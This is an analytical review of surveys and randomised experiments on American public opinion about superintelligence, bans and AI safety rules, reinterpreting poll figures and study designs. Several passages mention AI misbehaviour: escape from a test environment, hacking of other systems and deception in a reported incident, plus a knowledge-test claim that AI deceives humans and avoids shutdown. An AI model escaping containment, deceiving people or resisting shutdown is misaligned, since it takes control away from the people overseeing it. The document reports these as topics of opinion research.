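The rating scale may also have confused some people. About 23% of respondents called potential extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some of them presumably thought the danger too speculative to act on. Others may have chosen "very bad" because extinction would be very bad, which would have counted as the opposite of what they meant. If so, the true share who see extinction as a reason for restraint is higher than 66%.

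Respondents could judge only the risks on Bryson Gillette's list. For *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025 and asked those who rated the risks of AI to society as high to explain why in their own words. Of the 57% who saw high risks, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, such as people becoming lazy or thinking less critically. Misinformation was mentioned by 18%, people's ability to control AI by 17%, and crime and other malicious use by 11%.

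About 10% of all adults therefore gave control as their main reason for seeing high risks (17% of 57%), compared with the 66% who endorsed it from Bryson Gillette's list. Much of this difference comes from the questions. Pew asked for one main reason and about AI in general, while Bryson Gillette asked about superhuman AI and let people endorse every risk listed. But Bryson Gillette's list for superhuman AI left out the two most common concerns in Pew's survey, lost skills and misinformation. The 66% shows that people see loss of control as a serious objection when they read about it, but gives little indication of how many had it in mind beforehand.

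### Why similar ratings go with a majority for restriction

In the survey, 67% of respondents called scientific progress, the top-rated benefit, a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% called extinction, one of the top-rated risks, a good reason not to. Yet 64% opposed developing it under current conditions. One explanation is that many people accepted arguments on both sides. At least 33% must have agreed with both of these, and the ratings do not show which one they found stronger.

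Pew's survey suggests how respondents might have weighed the risks and benefits. In that survey, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, while 25% rated its benefits as high. Most Americans may well agree that curing diseases is a good reason to develop AI but doubt that the benefits will be large. However, Pew asked about AI in general, so the gap could be different for superintelligence.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that majorities called extinction and loss of control a "very good" reason not to build superintelligence. Transformer's publisher receives money from the institute. The table above doesn't show how strongly people felt because it combines "very good" with "somewhat good".

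A person who wants superhuman AI to cure diseases can consistently support a delay until developers can control it, because the cures would still come later. Some signers of the Statement went further and argued that the benefits do not require superintelligence. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted companies to develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines".

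The ratings for expert-level AI confirm that respondents did not simply add up the reasons. 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop it, while only 64% were persuaded by the top-rated risk, that systems would pursue their goals in harmful ways. Yet 57% opposed developing it under current conditions.

### What the 64% contains

Bryson Gillette also asked respondents for their overall position on superhuman AI. 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% thought development should go ahead only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe. The firm described these two groups, 64% in total, as "not bought in". It classed 16% as "ambiguous" and another 16% as "bought in", meaning that they wanted development to proceed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. About 4% gave no position.

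These answers support several accurate summaries that sound as if they came from different surveys.

| Summary | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who want a permanent ban | "Never" | 30% |
| Americans who want a prohibition for now | "Never" plus "only once safe" | 64% |
| Americans who would accept superhuman AI on some terms | "Only once safe" plus "bought in" | 50% |
| Americans who do not want it as quickly as possible | Everyone except the 5% who do | 95% |

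Transformer's subheading cited the 30% who rejected developing superintelligence under any conditions. TIME and Fortune (2025) both reported that 64% opposed developing it until it was provably safe, which attributes a condition to that 30%. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), made the same simplification. It also quoted Tegmark as saying that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure includes people who were undecided and the 11% who favoured normal business processes, which is arguably how companies are developing AI now.

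For the Statement, 64% is the most relevant figure, since both groups would want a prohibition today. If scientists came to agree that developers could build superintelligence safely, the 34% would be satisfied but the 30% would still object. This matters for the Statement's second condition, because public support could not rise above 70% unless some of the people who answered "never" changed their minds. The option that the 34% chose did not mention public consent, so it is unclear how many of them would insist on it.

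Support for a permanent ban could exceed 30%, because some people whose first choice is a conditional prohibition would prefer a permanent ban to no restriction. In the AIMS survey two years earlier, 63% of those with an opinion agreed with banning smarter-than-human AI, but the survey did not offer a ban with conditions. When Bryson Gillette offered that option, more than half of the people who wanted a prohibition chose it. The surveys used different samples, definitions and question formats, so the comparison is rough, but if many supporters of a ban mainly want safety, one would expect them to choose a conditional ban when it is offered.

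Opposition to superhuman AI was slightly higher overall than opposition to expert-level AI, and much more of it was unconditional. For expert-level AI, 17% answered "never" and 40% "only once safe", compared with 30% and 34% for superhuman AI.

Opponents, like the signers, came from across the political spectrum. The 64% resembled adults as a whole in ideology but were somewhat older and more often women. The 16% who were bought in differed more from the population. Two-thirds were men, 22% worked in technology and 47% were Republicans.

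### Knowledge and opposition

Bryson Gillette tested what respondents knew about AI by asking which of 16 things it could already do. The firm sorted respondents into high scorers (12 or more correct answers), moderate scorers (8 to 11) and low scorers (7 or fewer).

| Answer about superhuman AI | High scorers (24% of sample) | Moderate scorers (61%) | Low scorers (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction is a good reason not to build it | 79% | 65% | 48% |
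| Loss of control is a good reason not to build it | 77% | 66% | 52% |
| Scientific progress is a good reason to build it | 69% | 67% | 59% |
| Against development under current conditions | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| In favour of normal or fastest possible development | 13% | 15% | 23% |

The 31-point gap on extinction is far too large to be due to chance. The gap on scientific progress is only 10 points, so high scorers were more receptive to arguments on both sides, but especially to warnings. High scorers most often picked international scientific organisations to decide how to develop superhuman AI, while low scorers most often picked the technology companies.

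The institute concludes that people who know more about AI want tighter safeguards. But the test measured some of the beliefs it is supposed to explain. Respondents earned points for recognising that AI can already deceive humans and take action to avoid being shut down. Fewer than half got either item right, and anyone who did had a reason to worry about losing control. The threshold was 12 correct answers, so these two items could decide which group many people fell into.

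Carelessness could also widen the gap. People who click through a survey without reading tend to do badly on a knowledge test, and their other answers reveal little about their views. Low scorers rated all six risks between 48% and 52%, even though these included risks as different as extinction and changing social values. High scorers' ratings ranged from 66% to 79%. Genuine uncertainty would produce a similar pattern, and low scorers may have been less sure because they were more likely to have never used AI tools.

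Age and education also complicate the comparison. Of the high scorers, 47% were 55 or older and 53% had been to college. Older people were more opposed to superhuman AI, and Bryson Gillette did not adjust the comparison for age or education.

When the firm asked people to rate their own knowledge, the pattern reversed. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, as did 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning. A claim that "informed" Americans oppose superintelligence therefore holds for those who did well on the test, but much less for those who consider themselves informed.

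Other research supports a link between test scores and caution. *Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who understand AI less are more open to using it, because they are more likely to see it as magical and feel awe at what it can do. The study measured willingness to use AI products, not willingness to let companies build superintelligence, but the same awe could make low scorers less receptive to warnings.

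### Expecting what they oppose

In the survey, 67% of respondents thought superhuman AI would be developed, while 23% thought technical limits or governments would prevent it. For expert-level AI, the figures were 75% and 15%. Almost half of respondents (49%) expected superhuman AI within five years.

At least 31% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions but expected it to happen, since 64% were opposed and 67% expected it. Among high scorers on the knowledge test, 72% were opposed and 77% expected it, so at least 49% held both views. These high scorers were the group in the survey most likely to expect superhuman AI and also the most likely to oppose building it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people stop objecting once a technology seems inevitable, although a single survey can't show how any individual's views change.

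People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were less certain that superhuman AI would be developed. Of this group, 59% thought it would be and 36% thought something would prevent it.

Reading that Meta and OpenAI had announced plans to build superhuman AI may have raised respondents' expectations. Expectations may also be lower in other countries. The Swedish public survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that people considered transformative developments in AI unlikely. The two surveys worded their questions differently, so the comparison is imprecise.

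### Did the questionnaire favour restriction?

The Future of Life Institute defends its design by saying that respondents read definitions of the key terms, considered both benefits and risks, and took a knowledge test that allowed comparisons between groups. The definitions improve on AIMS, where a quarter of respondents thought superintelligence already existed. The descriptions were also fairly balanced. Most examples of superhuman AI were impressive achievements, and the closing sentence had one clause for each side.

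The institute also believes this was the first large public survey to address such systems specifically, and it encourages independent researchers to run more. Its claim to be first is debatable, since Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about high-level machine intelligence in 2018. But the call for independent surveys is sensible, because the institute is a campaign group and chose this survey's definitions, risks and policy options.

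The institute understated support for the status quo, which it described as fast, unregulated development, when it reported that only 5% supported it. That figure is the share who wanted AI "as quickly as possible". When respondents rated unrestricted development of advanced AI separately, 39% of low scorers supported it. Low scorers made up 15% of the sample, so the low scorers who supported it were by themselves about 6% of all respondents, more than the institute's 5%.

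Support for other policies overlapped even more. Among all respondents, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, about as many supported regulation like that for pharmaceuticals, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. The same share opposed superhuman AI under current conditions, but that was a separate question and the match is a coincidence. At least 37% must have supported both heavily regulated development and a pause, although a pause would stop the work that regulation would allow.

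"Regulation like software" was even more popular than the pause. At least a third of respondents must therefore have backed both the software model and the pharmaceutical model, even though drug makers need approval before they sell a product and most software companies do not. Among AI workers, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavily regulated development was the most popular option, so some of them supported both. People seem to have been approving of rules in general, and perhaps of any option they were shown. These ratings are good evidence that few Americans reject regulation, but it is hard to tell from them which kind people want. The question on overall positions is more informative because respondents had to choose.

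The line about superhuman AI arriving within "months or even weeks" of expert-level AI is the most obvious source of bias in the description. It presented the view of researchers who expect a rapid transition and left out the view of those who do not. Yet the line apparently did not convince most respondents, since Bryson Gillette found that few believed expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI.

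An experiment on a related question also suggests that the line had a limited effect. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to a message predicting that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Shorter timelines generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of limits on automation. All three messages increased concern, but none changed policy preferences. However, job loss is a more familiar threat than extinction, and people may hold firmer opinions about it, so a warning about superintelligence arriving within weeks could have more influence than these results suggest.

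## Randomised experiments: what news stories, images and arguments do to support for restriction

The surveys of 2023 and 2025 found that people who see more danger in AI are more likely to want restrictions, but couldn't establish whether the fear causes the preference. Researchers can test this experimentally by showing randomly chosen groups different texts or images, then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so any difference in their answers too large to be luck must come from what they were shown.

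Randomised experiments provide good evidence that messages change how dangerous people think AI is, weaker evidence that they change which policies people support, and very little evidence on how long these changes last. Most of the experiments are about AI in general, so their results apply to superintelligence mainly by analogy.

### Single sentences and film robots

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment, run in March 2020, on two common ways of presenting a new technology. All 1,936 participants, who were US adults, read Monmouth University's definition of AI, which refers to computers "able to think for themselves". One group also read a "social progress" sentence saying that some people believe AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. A second group read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying that some people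 believe AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither.

Bingaman and colleagues also randomised the pictures. Some people saw none, while others saw either two household assistants (Amazon's Echo and Apple's Siri), two friendly-looking robots, or menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and "banning artificial intelligence altogether". The researchers reversed the answers about a ban and averaged the three into a score from 0 to 4, where higher meant more support for AI.

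| Text | People | Average support for AI (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | 504 | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 473 | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 469 | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 490 | 2.41 |

The size of an effect is the difference between two groups' averages. People who read about social progress scored 0.18 points higher than people who read about Pandora's box. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, extends either side of that difference by about

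$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.91^2}{504}+\frac{0.93^2}{490}}\approx 0.11$$

where 0.91 and 0.93 are the two groups' standard deviations. The true effect is therefore probably between 0.07 and 0.29 points. Neither sentence differed significantly from no sentence at all. Each of those differences was 0.09 points, with an interval running from slightly below zero to about 0.21, so the experiment could not tell a small effect from none.

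The same fall in scale points can correspond to different changes in the share of supporters. A fall of 0.18 points could mean that 18 people in 100 moved from "somewhat support" to "neither", which would cut the share by 18 percentage points, or from "strongly support" to "somewhat support", which would leave it unchanged. In this experiment, 59% of the social progress group supported developing AI, compared with 55% of the Pandora's box group and 58% of those who read neither sentence.

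The pictures had no clear effect alone but mattered in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the household assistants with the social progress sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the Pandora's box sentence. This 0.48-point gap probably overstates the effect of matching pictures to words, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 groups of only about 120 people each, and small groups end up at the extremes partly by chance.

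### Articles and headlines

In May 2024, another team randomly assigned about 3,000 members of an opt-in US panel to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, a matching article on its risks, or no article. Both articles were roughly 400 words long and covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. The table shows each article's effect compared with no article.

| Question (scale of 1 to 7) | Benefits article | Risks article |
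|---|---|---|
| Future AI will have positive effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for further development of AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |

Support for developing AI differed by 0.91 points between readers of the two articles, or 15% of the scale. Bingaman and colleagues' two sentences produced a gap of 4.5%. The articles were longer and more detailed, which probably explains much of the difference, but the experiments also used different samples and took place four years apart.

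The comparisons with the control group are less reliable because the team removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so people who would have rushed through one stayed in. If those people hold different views of AI, some of the measured effect comes from who was left in each group. The comparison between the two articles largely avoids this problem because the same rule applied to both.

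Those articles were about AI's effects on everyday life. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the effects of news about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Some critics argue that such stories distract people from present problems, such as biased algorithms and misinformation, and so serve the interests of technology companies. In three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi showed people five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

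The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also found a rise of 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but this was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests they had run. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if no headline had any effect, about three of 69 tests would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance.

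Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher. The published p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

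### From perceived harm to support for policy

Messages seem to change beliefs about AI much more than they change support for rules. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read about AI's environmental benefits, about its energy use and emissions, or nothing at all. Participants then rated their views on scales from −100 to 100. Reading about energy use and emissions lowered their view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5. The table gives these effects, and those of the 2024 articles, as percentages of the scale's length.

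| Message | Change in beliefs about AI's effects | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 article on risks | 13% more negative | 3.5% higher |
| Brodeur and colleagues, environmental harm | 15% more negative | 2.7% higher |
| Brodeur and colleagues, environmental benefits | 10% more positive | 2.1% lower (not significant) |

The 2.7% rise is also statistically fragile. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for a change in the predicted direction, and obtained a p-value of 0.027. The two-sided test that most of these studies use would double it to 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

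A likely reason for the small effect on support for regulation is that the belief question was directly about what the text had described, while the policy question required people to weigh the new information against everything else they thought about companies and government. The scale doesn't explain the small effect, since average support in the control group was 42 out of 100, which left room for movement.

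These results help show whether perceived risk causes support for restriction or merely accompanies it, which the AIMS survey left open. In AIMS, each additional point of perceived risk went with about 0.6 points more support for bans. In the experiments, each point of change in beliefs came with a change of 0.2 to 0.3 points in support for regulation. This suggests that perceived harm does increase support for restriction, but by less than half as much as the AIMS correlation implies. Reverse causation or a general dislike of AI could account for the rest. The comparison is rough because the experiments dealt with beliefs about jobs or emissions rather than extinction, and measured support for regulation rather than bans.

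Experiments on job losses have also found little or no effect on policy preferences. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar work, and expected the strongest reaction from those whose own kind of job was threatened. On average, readers were only modestly more favourable to regulation than a placebo group. Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, found that a story about automation did not make Americans more supportive of government intervention. Menon and Zhang's forecasts of imminent job losses increased concern but did not change policy preferences.

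In Heinrich and Witko's experiment, only people who knew more about technology responded strongly. Similarly, in the 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, people who did well on a knowledge test found warnings about superhuman AI more convincing. Carelessness may have widened the gap in that survey, and it could also have affected the experiment, because people who skim a news story miss what it says.

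In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, attributing the same text to a scientist or to a journalist made almost no difference. Telling people that scientists agree may have more effect. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments in which such messages increased support for AI that serves social goals. If people respond in the same way to consensus about superintelligence, meeting the Statement on Superintelligence's condition of scientific consensus would help to meet its condition of public support.

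### Messages about extinction and superintelligence

Of these randomised experiments, Hoes and Gilardi's is the closest to the subject of superintelligence, because its headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity. But their article analyses how people perceived risks, not whether they wanted a ban. Bingaman and colleagues asked about a ban on all AI, not superintelligence specifically, and they combined the answers with others into a single score, which doesn't show how support for a ban changed. The studies of everyday effects, the environment and job losses apply to superintelligence only by analogy.

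The FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to communicate about social issues, published *Framing the Social Implications of AI* in 2026, but it tested the messages on 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The messages defined AI or described bias in it, for example by comparing AI to an amplifier that turns up prejudice already in the data. A separate pilot with 250 people, which is more relevant to surveys about superintelligence, found that describing AI as a process for finding patterns in data made people less likely to think of it as sentient. Even a pollster's neutral definition can therefore change what respondents imagine.

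In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigners should not lead with extinction. They expect people to push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers unconnected to their own lives. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest, followed by children, and existential risk came last.

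That ranking can help a campaign choose its slogan, but it does not measure persuasion. A message that finishes last among six themes can still change minds, and people are often poor judges of what would move them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues found in focus groups that people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the threat with politics, because they saw retraining as their own responsibility. The top-scoring theme may therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests. Existential risk scored low overall but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

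Hoes and Gilardi's results also count against the idea that people dismiss warnings of extinction, because headlines about existential risk increased perceived danger. A better explanation of Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, for which people had to choose one message out of four, is that extinction is a low priority for them. This is also consistent with the Future of Life Institute survey, in which most people endorsed extinction as a reason not to build superhuman AI but could endorse every other risk too.

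Real incidents may persuade people more than predictions do. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious played scripts about AI to groups of liberals and conservatives, who recorded their reactions with dials. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that in July, warnings from the technology executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped a closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed implausible to them.

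This was not a randomised test. The two rounds took place weeks apart, and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, including adding an acknowledgement that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The incident may well have caused the improvement, but only a test that assigned the old and new scripts at random could separate its effect from the rest.

Participants in the July round supported all six policies that Engagious proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing, mandatory incident reporting and an emergency "kill switch", but no pause or ban. People evidently don't need to fear extinction to support safety rules, though they might need to fear it to support a ban.

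Asking people whether they have changed their minds produces much larger estimates. In a pilot that Wilson describes on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risk. Afterwards, 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation, including 32% who said "much more supportive". By contrast, the 2024 article on risks raised the perceived importance of regulation by a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. The studies differed in both materials and method. Wilson's question was about change in people's views, and people who have just read a warning can guess what answer the organiser hopes for.

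Few randomised experiments deal directly with the international control of superintelligence. One author ran two, with only 39 and 40 Americans. An experiment with about 20 people in each of two groups will probably miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. That threshold is more than three times the effect of Bingaman and colleagues' sentences.

### Competing messages

Most of these experiments showed each person one side of the argument. In ordinary life people hear both, and many already have both in mind. In a panel survey by Brewer and colleagues (2022), respondents themselves brought up social progress as well as Pandora's box. One-sided experiments may therefore exaggerate how much a news story changes opinion in practice.

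The direct evidence for this objection is limited. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, people who read both sentences scored 2.55, close to the control group's 2.50, as one would expect if the messages cancelled out. But each sentence alone had such a small effect that there was little to cancel, and the researchers did not claim to have shown that the messages cancelled out. In YouGov's April 2023 test of question wordings, adding the critics' case made almost no difference to support for a pause, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

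Earlier exposure can also make an experiment understate the media's influence. Someone who has already read 50 stories about AI taking jobs will learn little from the 51st, however much the first 50 changed her mind. This may partly explain why the job-loss experiments found so little effect, and why an incident that most of Engagious' participants had never heard of made such an impression on them.

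The 2024 article on risks reduced support for developing AI by almost three times as much as the article on benefits raised it. But when the arguments are about regulation itself, its opponents may have the advantage. Gallego and Kuo, in *Preferences over AI Regulation*, tested three kinds of argument in China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States in 2024: the risks of AI, the costs of regulating it, and alternatives to government action. All three could affect support for regulation, but mentioning the costs reduced it the most in most policy areas. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence would make such arguments, so a poll that leaves them out probably overstates how much support would remain after a campaign.

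Opponents of US restrictions often argue that the country would lose ground to China. Some conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Zhang and Dafoe tested messages about a US–China arms race in an experiment in their 2018 survey. They conclude in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* that warning people of the danger also requires explaining the trade-offs between policies.

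Engagious also played participants a pro-AI script with promises of longer lives, more food and a stronger economy, and they did not believe many of its claims. This is weak evidence that optimistic arguments fail, because the firm was looking for the best case for safety rules and had less reason to perfect the opposing script. Companies with large advertising budgets could produce a better one.

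### How long the changes last

Bingaman and colleagues, Brodeur and colleagues and the 2024 articles experiment all measured opinions in the same survey in which people read the messages. An effect found minutes after reading may disappear within days. Bingaman and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only immediate effects, and recommend testing how long the effects last and what repeated exposure does.

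In one field experiment, researchers hired more than 1,500 American workers for paid online tasks, randomly gave them either an algorithm or a human as their boss, and surveyed them in three waves. They found no evidence that working for an algorithm affected support for using AI in public policy. If working for an algorithm doesn't change people's opinions, reading a single article may not have much lasting influence either, although a story about extinction is far more alarming than an algorithm that hands out tasks.

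Outside experiments, public attention to the risk of extinction from AI has been brief. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk. They found that the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on searches.

Concern about AI in general has lasted longer. The jump that Pew recorded in 2023 had not faded by June 2026. The polls can't separate the effect of that year's news coverage from the effect of ChatGPT itself, which millions of people were trying for the first time.

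## A ban against safety standards: the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll

In the experiments on AI's everyday and environmental harms, reading a warning raised support for regulation by about 3% of the scale. Changing the alternatives in a survey question can have a much larger effect. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely US voters to choose between a ban on more powerful AI, mandatory safety standards and no regulation, two at a time. The ban got 63% support against no regulation and 21% against safety standards.

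### The three pairings

The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through opt-in web panels. Its question described each policy in a few sentences:

- **No regulation:** companies that make AI models would face no additional rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Regulatory guardrails (mandatory safety standards):** developers of advanced AI would have to adopt safety measures and security standards. Their models would need guardrails against extreme risks, including the creation of bioweapons and AI evading human control.
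- **Ban:** building systems more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until research proved that they would be safe.

| Pairing | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Voters preferred standards to both a ban and no regulation, and a ban to no regulation, so as a group they ranked standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. Three pairings don't always produce a ranking, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

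### Did the same people answer each question?

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which break the answers down by group, list all 1,007 respondents for each of the three pairings. The same people therefore answered all three, although the institute's report mentions split-sample experiments, in which random parts of a sample see different versions of a question. This means we can infer something about individuals' answers from the totals.

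At least 42% of respondents chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over standards (63 − 21). At least 29% chose both the ban over no regulation and standards over the ban (63 + 66 − 100), which matches the order of preference among respondents overall. At least 44% preferred standards to both alternatives (78 + 66 − 100). The ban was the first choice of at most 21%.

The 42-point difference arises because the ban was paired with different alternatives. A voter who likes standards best and no regulation least will choose the ban over no regulation but standards over the ban, without having been confused or manipulated.

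A confused respondent might instead choose a ban over no regulation, no regulation over standards, and standards over a ban, which leaves no consistent ranking. At most 8% can have answered this way, because only 8% chose no regulation over standards. At most 17% can have made the opposite three choices, which are also inconsistent. The true shares are probably much smaller, but calculating them would require each respondent's individual answers.

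The two questions about a ban differed little apart from the alternative offered. The ban was listed second when paired with no regulation and first when paired with standards, so any advantage from being listed first should have raised support for the ban when the alternative was standards.

A newspaper could therefore report accurately that 63% of voters chose a ban or that 21% did. Either number is misleading without the alternative.

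### Who prefers a ban

The alternative also affects which groups appear keenest on a ban.

| Group | Chose a ban over no regulation | Chose a ban over standards |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 68% | 21% |
| Men | 58% | 21% |
| Aged 65 and over | 74% | 21% |
| Aged 35–49 | 53% | 20% |
| No college degree | 63% | 25% |
| College degree | 63% | 13% |
| Democrats | 73% | 26% |
| Republicans | 56% | 18% |

In the 2023 AIMS survey, women and older people supported bans slightly more, while education made no difference. The same pattern appears in this poll when the alternative to a ban is no regulation. When the alternative is safety standards, the gaps by gender and age disappear and a gap by education appears. Women and older voters seem more opposed to leaving AI unregulated, but no more likely to prefer a ban to safety standards.

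Graduates may have more faith that the government can write good rules. On another question, 68% of them preferred government-led standards to standards set by companies, compared with 58% of people without a degree.

The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible" and names an 11-point gap on export controls as the widest in the study, but its crosstabs contain wider gaps. Democrats, for example, were 17 points more likely than Republicans to choose a ban over no regulation. The parties were much closer on safety standards, which 64% of Democrats and 69% of Republicans preferred to a ban.

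### Data centres

The institute repeated the design with a more familiar subject, data centres in the respondent's own community. It used the same wording for the ban option both times: new data centres "would not be allowed to be built in your community".

| Pairing | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data centres, or data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
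| No data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Data centres with AI guardrails, or with no AI-specific rules | 73% | 6% | 20% |

Support for keeping data centres out fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails. The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and help for workers, such as retraining. All 1,007 respondents answered all three questions, so at least 19% of them rejected data centres in the first pairing but not in the second.

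This menu effect is less than half the size of the one for the ban on more powerful AI. The guardrails apply to the AI systems and to jobs, so they do not address objections to a data centre's noise or its use of electricity and water. Many of the 38% probably had such objections.

In the following weeks, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) independently surveyed US adults without making them choose between two policies, and 61% opposed a data centre near their home, up 12 points in four months. That is close to the 57% who rejected unregulated data centres, perhaps because people who hear nothing about safeguards assume there would be none.

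The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) overstates the result. It claims "majority support" for a local data centre with guardrails, but only 47% chose one over a ban. It also claims that large majorities of both parties would accept such a centre. Those majorities come from the third pairing, in which both options allowed data centres. When Democrats could choose a ban instead, they split 44% to 44%.

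### Voluntary and required rules

Support for voluntary rules also depends on the alternative offered. In June, 65% of voters preferred a required government review of advanced models before release, and 22% preferred a voluntary one. In the autumn, the AI Policy Institute found that three in four likely voters supported the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge by six AI companies. Unless opinion changed sharply in a few months, many people must have supported the pledge even though they preferred binding rules.

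The party pattern also reversed. Required review had been more popular with Democrats (70%) than Republicans (62%), but 88% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats supported the Accord. President Trump signed the Accord, so some people were probably responding to him as much as to its contents.

### How the wording helped standards

The AI Policy Institute says its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". But in the published wording of the three pairings, none of the options includes a counterargument such as slower innovation, red tape or competition with China.

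The wording also gave the standards option an advantage over the ban. Respondents read that standards would give models guardrails to prevent two frightening dangers, while the description of the ban mentioned no dangers. Respondents who took this literally would expect standards to stop AI from evading human control while development continued, so they would have little reason to want a ban. Those who doubted that such guardrails could work would have more reason to choose the ban, but the question did not mention that the guardrails might fail.

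Other questions in the same poll included the critics' case, and support for regulation was somewhat lower. Mandatory safety testing before release had 71% support, a formal review process 65%, and government testing for national security risks 59%. These questions covered different policies and used a different format, so the missing counterarguments may not explain the whole gap. In the institute's first poll, in July 2023, voters who had read brief arguments preferred thorough regulation to none by 58% to 15%, according to AI Impacts' list.

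Counterarguments would therefore probably narrow the 78–8 result without reversing it. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports similar margins for guardrails over no regulation, 81% to 8% in ten closely contested House districts in January and 81% to 6% in eight states in February. Outside the institute, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

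The poll doesn't show how standards would do against a ban if respondents heard objections to both, for example, that standards are too weak and that a ban is too costly.

### The off switch and proof of control

The poll's largest majorities came from three statements about control, with which respondents could agree or disagree.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% | 9% |
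| There is a serious risk of losing control of AI, and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 84% | 7% | 10% |
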